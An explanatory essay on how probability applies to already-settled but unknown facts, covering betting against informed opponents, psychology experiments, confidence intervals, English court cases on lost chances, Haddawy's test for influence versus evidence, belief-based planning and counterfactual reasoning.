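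If the opponent knows everything that has happened so far and nothing about the future, the set is the group of histories used earlier to calculate chances from a branching tree. Chances are the right probabilities for betting against someone who knows the whole past, and credences are the right ones for betting against someone with the same evidence as oneself.

Breaking even against every strategy is a strict requirement, and a person who has some idea of how her opponent behaves can do better by treating the offer as evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that he saw the coin and offers bets on heads only after tails, and an 80% chance that he offers them whatever happened. In 100 such games she can expect 90 offers, 40 of them after heads. When she receives an offer, her credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 4/9, and she should accept no less than $2.25. She treats the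 offer as the listener treated the witness's report.

She can also protect herself by choosing her side at random. A philosophy blog post, *shady gambles* (2008), considers one bet that wins $15 if a coin lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails, and a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. If she tosses a second coin to choose between them, her expected profit is $2.50 however the first coin landed, so it doesn't matter whether her opponent has seen it. This is why Hoefer, in his own example of a bet on yesterday's toss, required that he not choose who bets on which side.

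### When the opponent makes his choice

An opponent's power also depends on when he has to make his choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) compares a game in which a bookie picks the true probabilities from a permitted range before the agent makes an observation with one in which he picks them afterwards.

A coin has a 2/3 chance of heads, and a lamp shines red or green after the toss. The agent does not know how the colour is related to the coin, and the bookie may choose any relation that leaves the overall chance of heads at 2/3. If the bookie must choose before the lamp comes on, the agent should ignore the colour and always guess heads, which is right two times in three. If the bookie can choose after seeing red, he can make red a sure sign of either heads or tails, and the agent has no better protection than guessing at random.

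Halpern and Tuttle also consider agents that have no clock and an adversary who chooses when the bet happens. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times and the agent may bet that the latest toss landed heads. If the time of the bet doesn't depend on the results, the probability is 1/2. But an adversary who watches the tosses can wait for a tail, so the agent wins only if all ten land heads, which has a chance of 1/1,024.

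In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern (2018) applies the model to a well-known puzzle about not knowing the time. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and give her a drug after each waking that makes her forget it. When she wakes, the toss is settled but she doesn't know the result. Halpern reports that the method he and Tuttle proposed for agents without clocks gives heads a probability of 1/2, while another extension of their model gives 1/3. Both numbers make sense as betting odds. If she can bet $1 on heads at every waking, she loses $2 on tails, so she needs a payoff of $3 on heads to break even. If she can bet only once per experiment, she needs a payoff of $2.

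### Guessing before and after the throw

Guessing how an unseen die landed is as hard as guessing how it will land, but psychologists have found that people often treat the two differently. Lloyd Strickland, Roy Lewicki and Arnold Katz reported in 1966 that people playing a dice game bet more when they bet before the throw. In a 1970 study, Myron Rothbart and Mark Snyder gave undergraduates ten pennies each to bet on their guess about a die. Some guessed before throwing it, and others guessed after throwing it but before seeing the result. Those who guessed before the throw bet more and felt more confident of being right.

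Rothbart and Snyder suspected magical thinking, in which people half believe that a prediction can influence the die. But Brun and Teigen (1990), in *Prediction and postdiction preferences in guessing*, found in three studies that most people preferred to guess before the event, even where magical control was implausible. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky found in 1991 that people also preferred to bet on whether a share price would rise or fall in tomorrow's newspaper rather than yesterday's, though hardly anyone thinks that a guess can move the stock market.

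Two larger and more recent experiments did not reproduce the result. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, ran online lotteries with 794 and 800 people. Each participant had three of the numbers from 1 to 6 and won 20 cents if a computer picked one of them. Some chose their numbers and others received random ones, either before the computer picked the winning number or after it picked the number but before it revealed it. Participants then rated how likely they felt they were to win, or how confident they were.

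Schütze, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control*, gave students at the University of Rostock an imaginary €40 to spend on up to ten lottery tickets, and paid out one response in ten for real. Each ticket cost €4 and had a 50% chance of paying €9, which it did if a die landed on one of three winning numbers. All of a student's tickets won or lost together. Either the student or the experimenter chose the winning numbers, and students bought their tickets before the throw or after it, while the die lay hidden in a cup.

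| Experiment | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothbart and Snyder | Median bet, out of 10 pennies | 5 | 3 |
| Klusowski and colleagues, numbers chosen | Likelihood of winning, 1 to 9 | 5.60 | 5.38 |
| The same study, numbers assigned | Likelihood of winning, 1 to 9 | 5.52 | 5.39 |
| Their second study, numbers chosen | Confidence, 1 to 7 | 4.49 | 4.59 |
| The same study, numbers assigned | Confidence, 1 to 7 | 4.48 | 4.59 |
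| Schütze and colleagues, student chose | Average tickets bought | 4.46 | 4.20 |
| The same study, experimenter chose | Average tickets bought | 2.63 | 3.71 |

The differences in the online lotteries are small compared with their margins of error and go in opposite directions in the two studies. But these participants rated their chances instead of betting, so the results don't directly contradict Rothbart and Snyder's. The Rostock students did risk money, and they bought more tickets after the throw than before it when the experimenter chose the winning numbers.

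That result also needs some caution, because everyone in a given lecture hall bought tickets at the same stage, so differences between the 16 audiences could have produced some of the effect. An analysis of both groups together found no statistically significant effect of timing. These two studies make people's greater willingness to bet on future events look much less dependable than it does in *Uncertainty Revisited*, a law review article that describes it as well established by experiments.

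### Children and the hidden block

Children also treat the two situations differently. Robinson, Rowley and colleagues (2006), in *Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Relative Ignorance*, used a box with coloured doors. An experimenter pushed a toy block through one of the doors, and the children put out trays to catch it. When the block might be either orange or green, a child needed a tray under each door. In some trials the experimenter hadn't yet drawn the block from a bag. In others he had drawn it, looked at it and placed it behind its door, out of the child's sight.

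Of the 61 children, aged four to six, 46 covered both doors without prompting when the experimenter hadn't yet drawn the block, but only 25 did so when the block was already behind a door. In a second experiment, 30 children aged five and six helped an imaginary pet shop worker. 70% prepared for both possibilities when a pet had yet to arrive, and 40% did when it was already in one of two boxes. In a third experiment, children chose a picture to show what the worker knew. Among seven- and eight-year-olds, 16 out of 20 correctly chose "either box" when the pet was going to be in a box, and 9 out of 20 did when it was already there. Five- and six-year-olds did badly in both cases.

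When the outcome was already fixed, the children wrongly committed to one answer. Robinson and colleagues suggest that a hidden fact makes children think about their own ignorance, which leaves them less able to keep two possibilities in mind. In *Thinking about different types of uncertainty*, Beck, Robinson and Rowley add that children aged five to seven prefer to guess once the outcome is fixed, the opposite of the preference Brun and Teigen found.

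### Does fear of a better-informed opponent explain the results?

The betting game suggests one reason adults are reluctant to bet on the past. Once a die has landed, someone may know the result, and it is sensible to be wary of betting against that person. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed in 1995 that people are especially averse to uncertainty when they think others know something they don't. In experiments by Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin in 2002, participants bet more when nobody knew the probability of winning than when the experimenter knew it.

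But an informed opponent is dangerous only if he can adjust his offer to fit the result. Rothbart and Snyder's participants made their own guesses, so an experimenter who had secretly seen the die could not have used that knowledge against them by choosing the other side. Someone betting on yesterday's share price is protected in the same way if he is free to choose between a rise and a fall. Fearing an informed opponent would be a mistake in these cases, though people might carry the fear over from situations where it makes sense.

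Even as a habit, suspicion doesn't fit the Rostock results. Students should have been most suspicious when the experimenter had chosen the winning numbers and the die was already in the cup, yet they bought more tickets then than before the throw. Fear of losing to an opponent can't explain the children's behaviour either, because nobody was betting against them. In the pet shop experiments, the experimenter gave no sign of knowing where the pet was.

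Heath and Tversky argued that people prefer to bet where they feel competent, because they can take credit for being right, whereas being wrong about something they could have known exposes them to blame. For example, being wrong about yesterday's share price is more embarrassing than being wrong about tomorrow's. This explanation doesn't require an opponent, and it accounts for the older experiments better than fear does, but it too predicts fewer tickets after the throw in Rostock.

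### How people word their uncertainty

People also seem to distinguish chance from ignorance in the way they speak. Gülden Ülkümen, Craig Fox and Bertram Malle (2016) found in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* that speakers tend to use phrases like "I am 90% sure" when they think they lack knowledge, and phrases like "there is a 90% chance" when they think the outcome is random. The pattern appeared in two years of New York Times articles and in experiments where people chose the more natural way to describe various events.

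When a speaker said she was "sure" to some degree, participants tended to assume she was relying on a feeling of knowing about the particular case. When she spoke of a "chance", they were more likely to assume she had considered how often such things happen.

Fox and his colleagues treat randomness and knowability as separate dimensions, so a person can regard the same event as high in both. For example, a tossed coin covered by a hand landed at random, and anyone could find out the result by lifting the hand. The choice of words therefore doesn't depend simply on whether an event is past or future.

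Suppose a football fan who hasn't heard the score says there is a fifty-fifty chance her team won. The research gives some reason to think she isn't just reporting a credence, because she said "chance" and not "sure". But she could be thinking of the chance before kick-off, which the zero-or-one rule allows to be a half.

Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, found that people give probabilities closer to zero or one for events they regard as more knowable and less random. In one of their studies, people judged basketball games between teams whose tournament rankings they could see, and those who thought of the results as knowable gave more extreme probabilities.

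*Investor Behavior Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Daniel Walters and colleagues, 2023) later extended this work to decisions, with nine studies of investors. Those who saw the stock market as knowable were more likely to seek expert advice, and those who saw it as random were more likely to spread their money across investments. Both responses make sense, because advice can reduce an investor's ignorance but not the market's randomness.

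### Confidence intervals

Statisticians face the problem of the covered coin whenever they report a confidence interval, a range calculated from data to estimate an unknown quantity. Suppose someone weighs a bag of sugar four times on a scale whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 grams. The average of four independent readings has a standard deviation of 1 gram. Before the weighing, there is a 95% chance that the average will fall within 1.96 grams of the true weight, whatever that weight is, and so that a range extending 1.96 grams either side of the average will contain it.

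The readings average 502 grams, so the interval runs from 500.04 to 503.96. Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals, considered in 1937 whether there is still a 95% probability that a calculated interval contains the true value, and wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative". The true weight is a constant, and so are the two ends of the interval once they are calculated. Neyman therefore allowed only a probability of one if the weight lies between them and zero if it doesn't. The 95% is how often the method produces an interval that contains the true weight.

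Neyman's reasoning differs slightly from the zero-or-one rule. The bag's weight was already fixed before the weighing, and the readings fixed only the interval. The argument would also apply to a constant of nature, which isn't an event and has no date.

A Bayesian can accept all this and still ask how confident someone who has seen the interval should be that it contains the true weight. A chance of "zero or one" doesn't answer that question. To get a credence from the readings, she also needs a credence she held before seeing them. If she began with no preference among the weights anywhere near 502 grams, her credence that the interval contains the true weight should be 95%, the same as the classical confidence level.

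If she knows more, the numbers can differ. Suppose the bag came from a machine that fills bags to an average of 500 grams, with a standard deviation of 1 gram. This information is as precise as the average of the readings, so she should give the two equal weight. Her best estimate is then 501 grams, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. Her credence that the true weight lies between 500.04 and 503.96 grams should be about 91%.

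The gap is wider in an example from James Berger and Robert Wolpert's *The Likelihood Principle*. An instrument measures an unknown number, and each reading is equally likely to be one too high or one too low. Someone takes two independent readings. If they differ, she reports the number halfway between them, which must be right. If they agree, she reports one less than the reading, which is right only if both were too high. The readings differ half the time, and when they agree she is right half the time, so the method is right 75% of the time.

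But she never has a good reason to be 75% confident after seeing the readings. If they are 9 and 11, the number is certainly 10. If they are both 11, the number is either 10 or 12, and if she had no prior reason to favour either, she should be 50% confident that it is 10. The 75% is the average of her confidence in these two cases.

Anyone who ignored this would lose money to an opponent who sees the readings. Suppose she will always pay 75 cents for a bet that returns $1 if her report is correct. The opponent can choose to offer the bet only when the readings agree, and she will lose an average of 25 cents each time. A method's success rate is a safe guide to betting only when the opponent's offers don't depend on the data or the true value.

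### Past facts and future possibilities in court

English civil courts treat uncertain past events differently from uncertain future ones. In *Mallett v McMonagle* (1970), a House of Lords case about compensation for a dead man's family, Lord Diplock said that a court decides what happened in the past on the balance of probabilities: "Anything that is more probable than not it treats as certain." For events that may happen in the future, or would have happened but for the accident, the court estimates the chance and adjusts the damages to match.

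If a claimant has a 30% chance of needing a £10,000 operation, the court can award £3,000 for it. But if there is a 30% probability that the defendant caused the injury, the claimant gets nothing, and at 51% the court treats causation as certain.

In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a 13-year-old boy injured his hip in a fall, and the hospital did not diagnose the injury for five days. Part of the joint lost its blood supply, which left him with a permanent disability. The trial judge found a 75% chance that this would have happened even with prompt treatment. He valued the disability at £46,000 and awarded the boy a quarter of that, £11,500, for the lost 25% chance of recovery.

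The House of Lords overturned the award. By the time the boy reached the hospital, it was already settled whether enough blood vessels had survived the fall to save the joint. The court treated it as certain that too few had survived, because the probability of this was 75%. It therefore concluded that the delay had made no difference to the disability. The boy kept only £150 for the pain he suffered during the five-day delay.

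The zero-or-one rule partly supports this decision. If the state of the blood vessels determined whether treatment would work, the boy had no objective 25% chance for the hospital to destroy. Either doctors could save his joint or they couldn't, and the 25% was a credence. But the rule doesn't explain why the court should round that credence down to zero. A person who is 75% confident that the joint was beyond saving shouldn't act as though she were certain.

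The main criticism of the rule is that it awards all or nothing. In 100 cases like *Hotson*, the delay would cause about 25 of the disabilities, and the hospital would pay for none of them. If the delay instead caused about 75, the hospital would pay for all 100. If the hospital paid £11,500 in each of the original 100 cases, it would pay the right total, but no patient would receive the right amount.

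One argument for awarding all or nothing is that it can produce a smaller average error in a single case. If the court awards nothing, there is a 25% probability that it underpays the boy by £46,000, an average error of £11,500. If it awards £11,500, there is a 25% probability that it underpays him by £34,500 and a 75% probability that it overpays him by £11,500, an average error of £17,250. But the errors from awarding all or nothing can all be in the same direction, and patients whose chances were always below half would bear all of them.

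The House of Lords returned to the problem in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor had wrongly told a patient that a lump under his arm was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by about nine months. The judge found that the delay had cut his chance of surviving disease-free for ten years from 42% to 25%. Since the chance had been below half before the delay, the patient couldn't show that prompt treatment would probably have cured him. By three votes to two, the Lords refused to compensate him for the reduction in his chance itself.

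Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, argued that the law regards everything as having a determinate cause. On this view, uncertainty about what caused a past event, or about whether a past event will cause a future one, is only a lack of knowledge, which the law handles by requiring one side to prove its case. This fits *Hotson*, where the question was about the state of some blood vessels on a particular day. It fits less well with the rule for future losses, because courts award damages in proportion to the chance that a claimant will need an operation, even though that too is only unknown if everything has a determinate cause.

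Lord Nicholls, dissenting, objected that a patient who loses a 45% chance of recovery suffers as real a loss as one who loses a 55% chance. If doctors owed a duty only to patients with better than even chances, they would owe nothing of value to the most seriously ill.

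## How to tell whether an action changes an outcome or only gives evidence about it

In *Hotson*, the court had to decide whether the delay changed what happened to the boy's hip or merely came before it. Similarly, a mechanic who can't tell causes from symptoms may repair a symptom and leave the fault. A planning program must distinguish acts that would change the world from acts that would only provide information about it. Haddawy added credence to his logic of chance partly to make this distinction, and he gave a test for each kind of act.

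Let C be a person's present credence, let A be an outcome, and let B be an act, an event or a condition.

- B is evidence about A if C(A | B) differs from C(A).
- B influences A if, for some number x, C(A | the chance of A just before B was x, and B) differs from x.

The second test supposes that she knows the chance of the outcome at the last moment before B. By Miller's principle, her credence in the outcome would then equal that chance. If adding B to what she knows leaves her credence the same, B could only have been evidence of what the chance was, which she already knows. If adding B changes her credence, B has changed the chance.

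### The shiny coin and the magnet

In Haddawy's example, someone is about to toss a coin of unknown bias. Shiny coins are more often biased towards heads, and switching on a magnet makes any coin more likely to land heads. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of heads is 0.8 if the coin is biased towards heads and 0.4 if it is biased towards tails, and that an onlooker thinks the two biases equally likely. Her credence in heads is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

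Suppose also that 60% of the coins biased towards heads are shiny, but only 20% of the others. If she sees that this coin is shiny, her credence that it is biased towards heads rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Her credence in heads becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The magnet raises the chance of heads from 0.8 to 0.9 for one kind of coin and from 0.4 to 0.5 for the other. Nobody was likely to use it, so the chances of heads just before someone does are very close to 0.8 and 0.4. Switching it on gives her no evidence about the bias, so her credence in each kind of coin stays at 0.5, and her credence in heads becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

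| Credence in heads, given | The coin is shiny | The magnet is on |
|---|---|---|
| That fact alone | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| That fact, and an earlier chance of 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| That fact, and an earlier chance of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The first test gives the same result for both, since each raises her credence from 0.6 to 0.7. In the second test, where she already knows the earlier chance, the shine makes no difference to her credence, but the magnet still adds 0.1. Someone who wants heads should therefore use the magnet and not bother polishing the coin.

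Haddawy assumes that the magnet changes the chance and that the shine doesn't, and uses the logic only to derive the credences from those assumptions.

He also points out that B can influence A without being evidence about it. Suppose a helper who knows each coin's bias occasionally uses the magnet, three times as often on coins biased towards tails. When the onlooker learns that the magnet is on, her credence that the coin is biased towards heads falls to 0.25. Her credence in heads is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as before. The evidence that the coin is biased towards tails cancels out the effect of the magnet's pull towards heads. The second test still detects the influence, because the bottom two rows of the table stay the same.

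The test says whether the magnet has an influence, but not how likely heads would be if the onlooker used the magnet herself. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, defines a "causal probability" that answers this second question. For an act A and an outcome O,

causal probability of O under A = the sum, over each possible background b, of P(b) × P(O | A and b)

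A background is a possible state of the world up to the act. Each background keeps the probability it had before the act, even if the act is evidence about which background is actual. In the magnet example, this gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, regardless of the helper's habits. In Pollock's account, causal probability runs only forward in time.

### Why no act influences the past

Haddawy proves that anyone whose credences obey his logic is certain that nothing influences the past. In his proof, A is a fact or event that is over by the time B begins, and x is any value that the chance of A might have had just before B.

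1. If x is one, her credence in A given that chance is one. Further evidence can't lower a credence of one, so it is still one when she adds B.
2. If x is zero, her credence in A is zero for the same reason, and adding B leaves it at zero.
3. If x is anything in between, the zero-or-one rule gives the supposition a credence of zero. Haddawy reads "C(A | Y) = x" as shorthand for "C(A and Y) = x × C(Y)", so the equation holds because both sides are zero.

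No value of x makes the two sides differ, so B doesn't influence A.

The onlooker can still change her credence about the past by acting, as she does when she lifts the hand from the covered coin. What she sees is evidence about how the coin landed, but her decision to look is not, because before she lifts the hand, her credence in heads given that she will look is still a half.

The third step depends entirely on the zero-or-one rule. Suppose we follow Hoefer and say that yesterday's toss still has a 1/2 chance of heads. A witness who is right 90% of the time now reports that the coin landed heads. Someone who knows that the chance was 1/2 just before the report, and who hears the report, should have a credence of 0.9 in heads. That differs from 1/2, so today's report influences yesterday's toss by Haddawy's test.

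Hoefer can avoid that absurd result by choosing a different test. The test could hold fixed everything that happened before the report, as Pollock's backgrounds do. That would include how the coin landed, so the report could not change the outcome. The example therefore shows that Haddawy's test depends on the zero-or-one rule, but not that the rule is true.

The theorem isn't independent evidence that the past is beyond influence either. Haddawy made his trees branch only towards the future because he assumed that acts affect only what comes later. The proof does support his definition, though, because the right order of cause and effect follows even though the second test doesn't require it.

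A planning program needs to account for the order of cause and effect. A car's engine is usually warm fifteen minutes after the car starts, so a warm engine fifteen minutes from now is good evidence that the car starts now. A program that looked only for evidence might plan to warm the engine later to make the car start now. Haddawy uses this case to explain why the conditions for an act's success have to influence that success and not just indicate it.

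### Starting a car in the cold

Haddawy's simplest planning example is a car that someone will try to start. There is a 70% chance of frost. Without frost the car is certain to start, and with frost it has a 57% chance. The overall chance is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.699

or about 70%. By the time the driver turns the key, it is settled whether there is frost. The chance that the car will start is then either 57% or 100%, and it can't be 70%. By the expected-chance rule, a driver who hasn't checked should keep a credence of about 70%.

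If the car fails to start, that is conclusive evidence of frost. But preventing the failure, for example with a jump start, wouldn't have made the evening any warmer.

The plans "turn the key" and "check first" have the same probability of success, 0.699, if she turns the key whatever the thermometer reads. If she instead heats the garage first, and the heater removes the frost in 80% of cases, the chance of frost when she turns the key falls to 0.14, and the probability of starting rises to 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.57, or about 94%.

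Checking helps only if the driver might act differently as a result. Suppose she could take a taxi instead. Getting there in her own car is worth 100 points, and not getting there is worth nothing. A taxi would always get her there, but the fare makes that worth less than 100.

| Value of taking a taxi | Best plan without checking | Value of checking first | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
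| 50 | Turn the key: 69.9 | 69.9 | 0 |
| 60 | Turn the key: 69.9 | 72 | 2.1 |
| 80 | Take the taxi: 80 | 86 | 6 |

In the bottom row, she takes the taxi if there is frost and her own car if there isn't. This plan is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 100 = 86. In the top row, turning the key is worth 57 even in frost, which is more than the taxi is worth, so she would turn it whatever the thermometer showed.

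Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, define the value of information as this kind of gain, the value of the best plan that uses observations minus the value of the best plan that ignores them. It is never negative if observing carries no penalty. If reading the thermometer lost the driver more than 6 points, she would do better to skip it even in the bottom row.

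Trying to do something can also be evidence about a settled fact. Haddawy's longer example is a plan to start a car and drive to a restaurant. He multiplies a 76% chance that the car starts by an 80% chance of getting a table soon enough, which gives about 60%. He then multiplies by 0.95 twice, once because the car must be at home for the diner to start it, and again because it must be at home for her to drive it away. This gives a lower bound of 54%. But if nobody can try to start a car that isn't there, the attempt is conclusive evidence that the car is at home, even though it doesn't cause the car to be there. The second 0.95 is then unnecessary, and the bound rises to 57%.

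### Two effects of one chance event

Two things can be correlated because a third thing causes both. Pollock takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which smoking is harmless but a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Suppose 20% of people have the gene, and 60% of those with the gene smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that the chance of cancer is 50% with the gene and 5% without it.

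A person's credence that she will get cancer is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. Given that she smokes, her credence that she has the gene rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6, and her credence in cancer rises to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. Smoking is therefore strong evidence of cancer. By Haddawy's second test, smoking has no influence on cancer, which is correct. Whether she has the gene was settled before she was born, so just before she lights a cigarette her chance of cancer is already 50% or 5%, and smoking doesn't change it. Pollock's formula gives the same result, since the causal probability of cancer under smoking is 0.14, equal to her original credence.

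The test goes wrong when a chance event produces both effects at the same moment. *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* describes Wesley Salmon's example of an energetic photon colliding with an electron that is almost at rest. Energy is conserved, so the more the electron carries away, the less is left for the photon. The two energies are strongly correlated even for someone who knows everything about the particles before they collide.

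For simplicity, suppose that just before the particles separate, the electron and the photon each have a 50% chance of getting the larger share of the energy. Someone who knows these chances and also knows that the electron gets the larger share should have zero credence that the photon gets it. Because that credence differs from the photon's 50% chance, the test counts the electron's energy as an influence on the photon's. By the same reasoning, it also counts the photon's energy as an influence on the electron's, although the collision in fact produces both energies.

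The mistake comes from measuring the chance just before the first effect. If B is a detector registering the electron a moment later, the energies are already settled when B begins, and the test correctly gives the result that the reading is only evidence. Pollock's definition avoids the mistake because his backgrounds include everything up to and including the instant of the act, and therefore the photon's energy. However, this definition assumes that nothing can influence anything else at the same instant.

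The mistake does little harm in planning, because a single chance event rarely produces both a person's act and another result. An experimenter can't choose the electron's energy without interfering with the collision, and the chances would then be those of a different set-up.

### Limits of the logic

Haddawy's logic also rules out instantaneous effects. Two histories share a past at a given time only if they agree up to and including that time, so some time, however short, must pass between an event and its effects.

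Haddawy's logic has no complete set of axioms. Halpern had shown that no mechanical procedure can list all the valid sentences of a simpler logic of probability. Haddawy translates every sentence of that logic into his own by giving all its facts the same fixed time, so a procedure that listed every valid sentence of his logic would also list those of Halpern's. He didn't consider this a serious problem. His axioms are sound and strong enough for all the inferences in his paper, and he didn't expect anyone to solve planning problems by running a theorem prover for the logic.

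The logic doesn't include a rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them, so in the coin example we have to assume that the coin's bias will be the same when someone switches on the magnet. Haddawy notes that deriving this would need a separate theory of persistence.

The test can also miss the influence of an act that is certain to happen. Suppose a timer is sure to switch on the magnet. The chance of heads just beforehand already reflects the magnet's effect, so for a coin biased towards heads it is 0.9. Adding the information that the magnet comes on leaves credence at 0.9, and the test detects no influence. If the timer had only a 50% chance of working, the earlier chance would be 0.85, and the same information would raise credence to 0.9, so the test would detect the influence. The test is therefore more useful to a planner who hasn't yet decided what to do than to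 an engineer explaining a machine that always does the same thing.

### Planning with a belief about a fixed state

Many current planning systems are in the driver's position, because part of the situation is already fixed but hidden from them. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) points out that a robot with limited sensors is uncertain about the current state as well as future ones. The standard mathematical model of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner keeps a belief that assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. This belief is a credence, so it can give frost a probability of 70% even though the garage is already either frosty or not.

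The planner updates its belief in two steps, which *Belief-State Engine* (2026) calls prediction and correction. It first works out how its act may have changed each possible state, then reweights the states by how well they fit what it observes. In symbols, the new belief in a state s′ is proportional to

P(observation | s′) × the sum, over each earlier state s, of P(s′ | s and the act) × the old belief in s

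The driver's heater affects the first step. It removes frost 80% of the time, so her belief that there will be frost when she turns the key falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A thermometer affects the second step. If it is right 90% of the time and shows no frost, her belief falls from 0.7 to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21. The two results are similar, as they were for the magnet and the shine, but the thermometer changes only her belief, while the heater can also remove the frost.

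In some problems, none of the planner's acts changes the hidden state. Chen, Bima and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Guided Sequential Assay Planning in Drug Discovery*, plan laboratory tests on a new compound. The compound's properties are fixed, and a test gives evidence about them without changing them. The prediction step therefore leaves the state unchanged, and beliefs change only through Bayes' rule. The planner weights past compounds by how closely they match the new compound's results so far, then uses those weights to simulate what the next test might show. It recommends further tests until it is confident enough to stop.

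In a real task involving drugs for the central nervous system, this method used up to 92% fewer resources than established rules of thumb. On an artificial problem with a known best policy, Chen and colleagues report that it matched that policy 47% of the time, compared with 36% for a deterministic method. The results depend on past compounds resembling the new one, because the planner has no other information about what a test will show.

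*Belief-State Engine* adds an explicit belief to planners built on language models, and *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) has such planners consider actions meant to gather information, such as the driver reading the thermometer.

Exact planning with beliefs is usually impractical because the number of possible histories grows quickly. With two acts and two possible observations at each step, a ten-step plan has over a million histories. Ignoring the observations leaves 1,024. The algorithm of Laouar and colleagues therefore skips observations that would improve the plan by less than a chosen fraction of its value. In the driver's case, with a taxi worth 80 points, ignoring the thermometer loses 6 points out of 86, or about 7%. With a threshold of 10%, a planner would take the taxi without checking the thermometer, but with a threshold of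 5% it would check first.

They decide by value because an observation can change a belief a great deal without changing the best act. For example, when the taxi is worth only 50 points, an accurate thermometer reading moves the driver's belief in frost from 0.7 to one or zero, but she turns the key either way.

### Updating on evidence before simulating an act

A planner asks what will happen if it acts. After the event, people also ask what would have happened if they had acted differently. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a three-step method for answering this, which *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) sets out with a small example:

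1. Abduction: update beliefs about the hidden background on what actually happened.
2. Action: set the variable in question to its new value.
3. Prediction: work out the outcome from the updated background and the new value.

In the example, a hidden rule turns an input of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1. It might copy the input, reverse it, always give 0 or always give 1. If the input was 0 and the output was 0, the rule must either copy the input or always give 0. If all four rules were equally likely at first, these two now have a probability of 1/2 each. Had the input been 1, the copying rule would have given 1 and the other would still have given 0. The probability that the output would still have been 0 is therefore 1/2.

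The same method applies to the car. Suppose the driver turned the key without heating the garage, and the car didn't start. We want the probability that it would have started if she had heated the garage. Assume that some batteries can start the car in frost and others can't, and that heating the garage doesn't change which kind she has. The car's failure to start shows that there was frost and that her battery couldn't cope with it. The heater would have had an 80% chance of removing the frost, and if the frost had remained, the car still wouldn't have started, so the probability that it would have started is 80%.

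Without the abduction step, the answer would be 94%, the heater's success rate across all evenings. If she updated only on the frost and forgot what she had learned about the battery, she would get 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.57, or about 91%.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses computer programs with hidden values to test whether language models can do this. Without hidden values to infer, asking what would have happened is the same as asking what an act does in general. Earlier tests often gave the model all the relevant information, so they couldn't show whether it could do the first step, which is to infer the hidden values.

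The step also matters for systems that generate video of possible driving scenes. Suppose a recording shows a car braking and a cyclist then turning left, and an engineer wants to see what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. A system that uses only the footage from before the braking may generate a cyclist who goes straight. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) argues that, to predict what would have happened in the same world, the system should first use the rest of the recording to infer what the other road users did, then change the car's action and predict the result.

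Pearl's second step also works when the timer is certain to switch the magnet on. *Transporting the Past* (2026) explains that an intervention replaces whatever normally determines a variable, so the engineer can still set the magnet to "off" in the model. For a coin biased towards heads, this lowers the chance of heads from 0.9 to 0.8. The model therefore detects the influence that Haddawy's test misses.

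*Transporting the Past* contrasts interventions with "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the normal mechanisms and change the background to fit. For example, suppose frost stopped a driver's car from starting, and we ask what would be true if it had started. Under an intervention, the car starts and the frost is still there. Under a backtracking reading, the car starts in the normal way, perhaps because there was no frost. A successful start would therefore have been evidence that there was no frost, but the driver could not have prevented the frost by starting her car.

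## How to choose when something relevant is already settled

Once the driver is sitting in her car, she can't change whether there is frost, but she still has to choose between turning the key and calling a taxi. Causal decision theory, the view that acts should be judged by what they would bring about, gives a procedure for such choices:

1. List the ways the facts beyond her influence may be, in enough detail to give every outcome a chance under every act.
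2. Weight each item on the list by her present credence in it, without adjusting that credence for the act she is considering.
3. For each act and each item, multiply the value of every possible outcome by the chance it would have if she performed the act, and add up the results.
4. Average each act's totals, using the weights from step 2, and choose an act with the highest average.

Let A be an act, O an outcome and K one of the ways the facts beyond her influence may be. In symbols,

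causal value of A = the sum, over every K and O, of C(K) × (chance of O under A in K) × (value of O)

For the driver, K is either frost or no frost, and the formula gives turning the key the same 69.9 points we found earlier.

Skyrms published a formula of this kind in 1980, and Lewis published another in 1981. Skyrms's Ks describe the causally relevant factors outside the person's influence, and his formula uses her credence in the outcome given the act and K where the formula above uses a chance. Lewis's Ks, which he called dependency hypotheses, are each a complete account of how the things she cares about depend on what she does. The two formulas usually agree.

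The procedure compares how things would turn out, not what she would cause. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment gives an example in which you and Mary each have a button. If either of you presses today, the world will improve tomorrow, and you are certain that Mary will press hers this evening. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement. But the world will improve whether or not you press, so pressing and not pressing have the same value.

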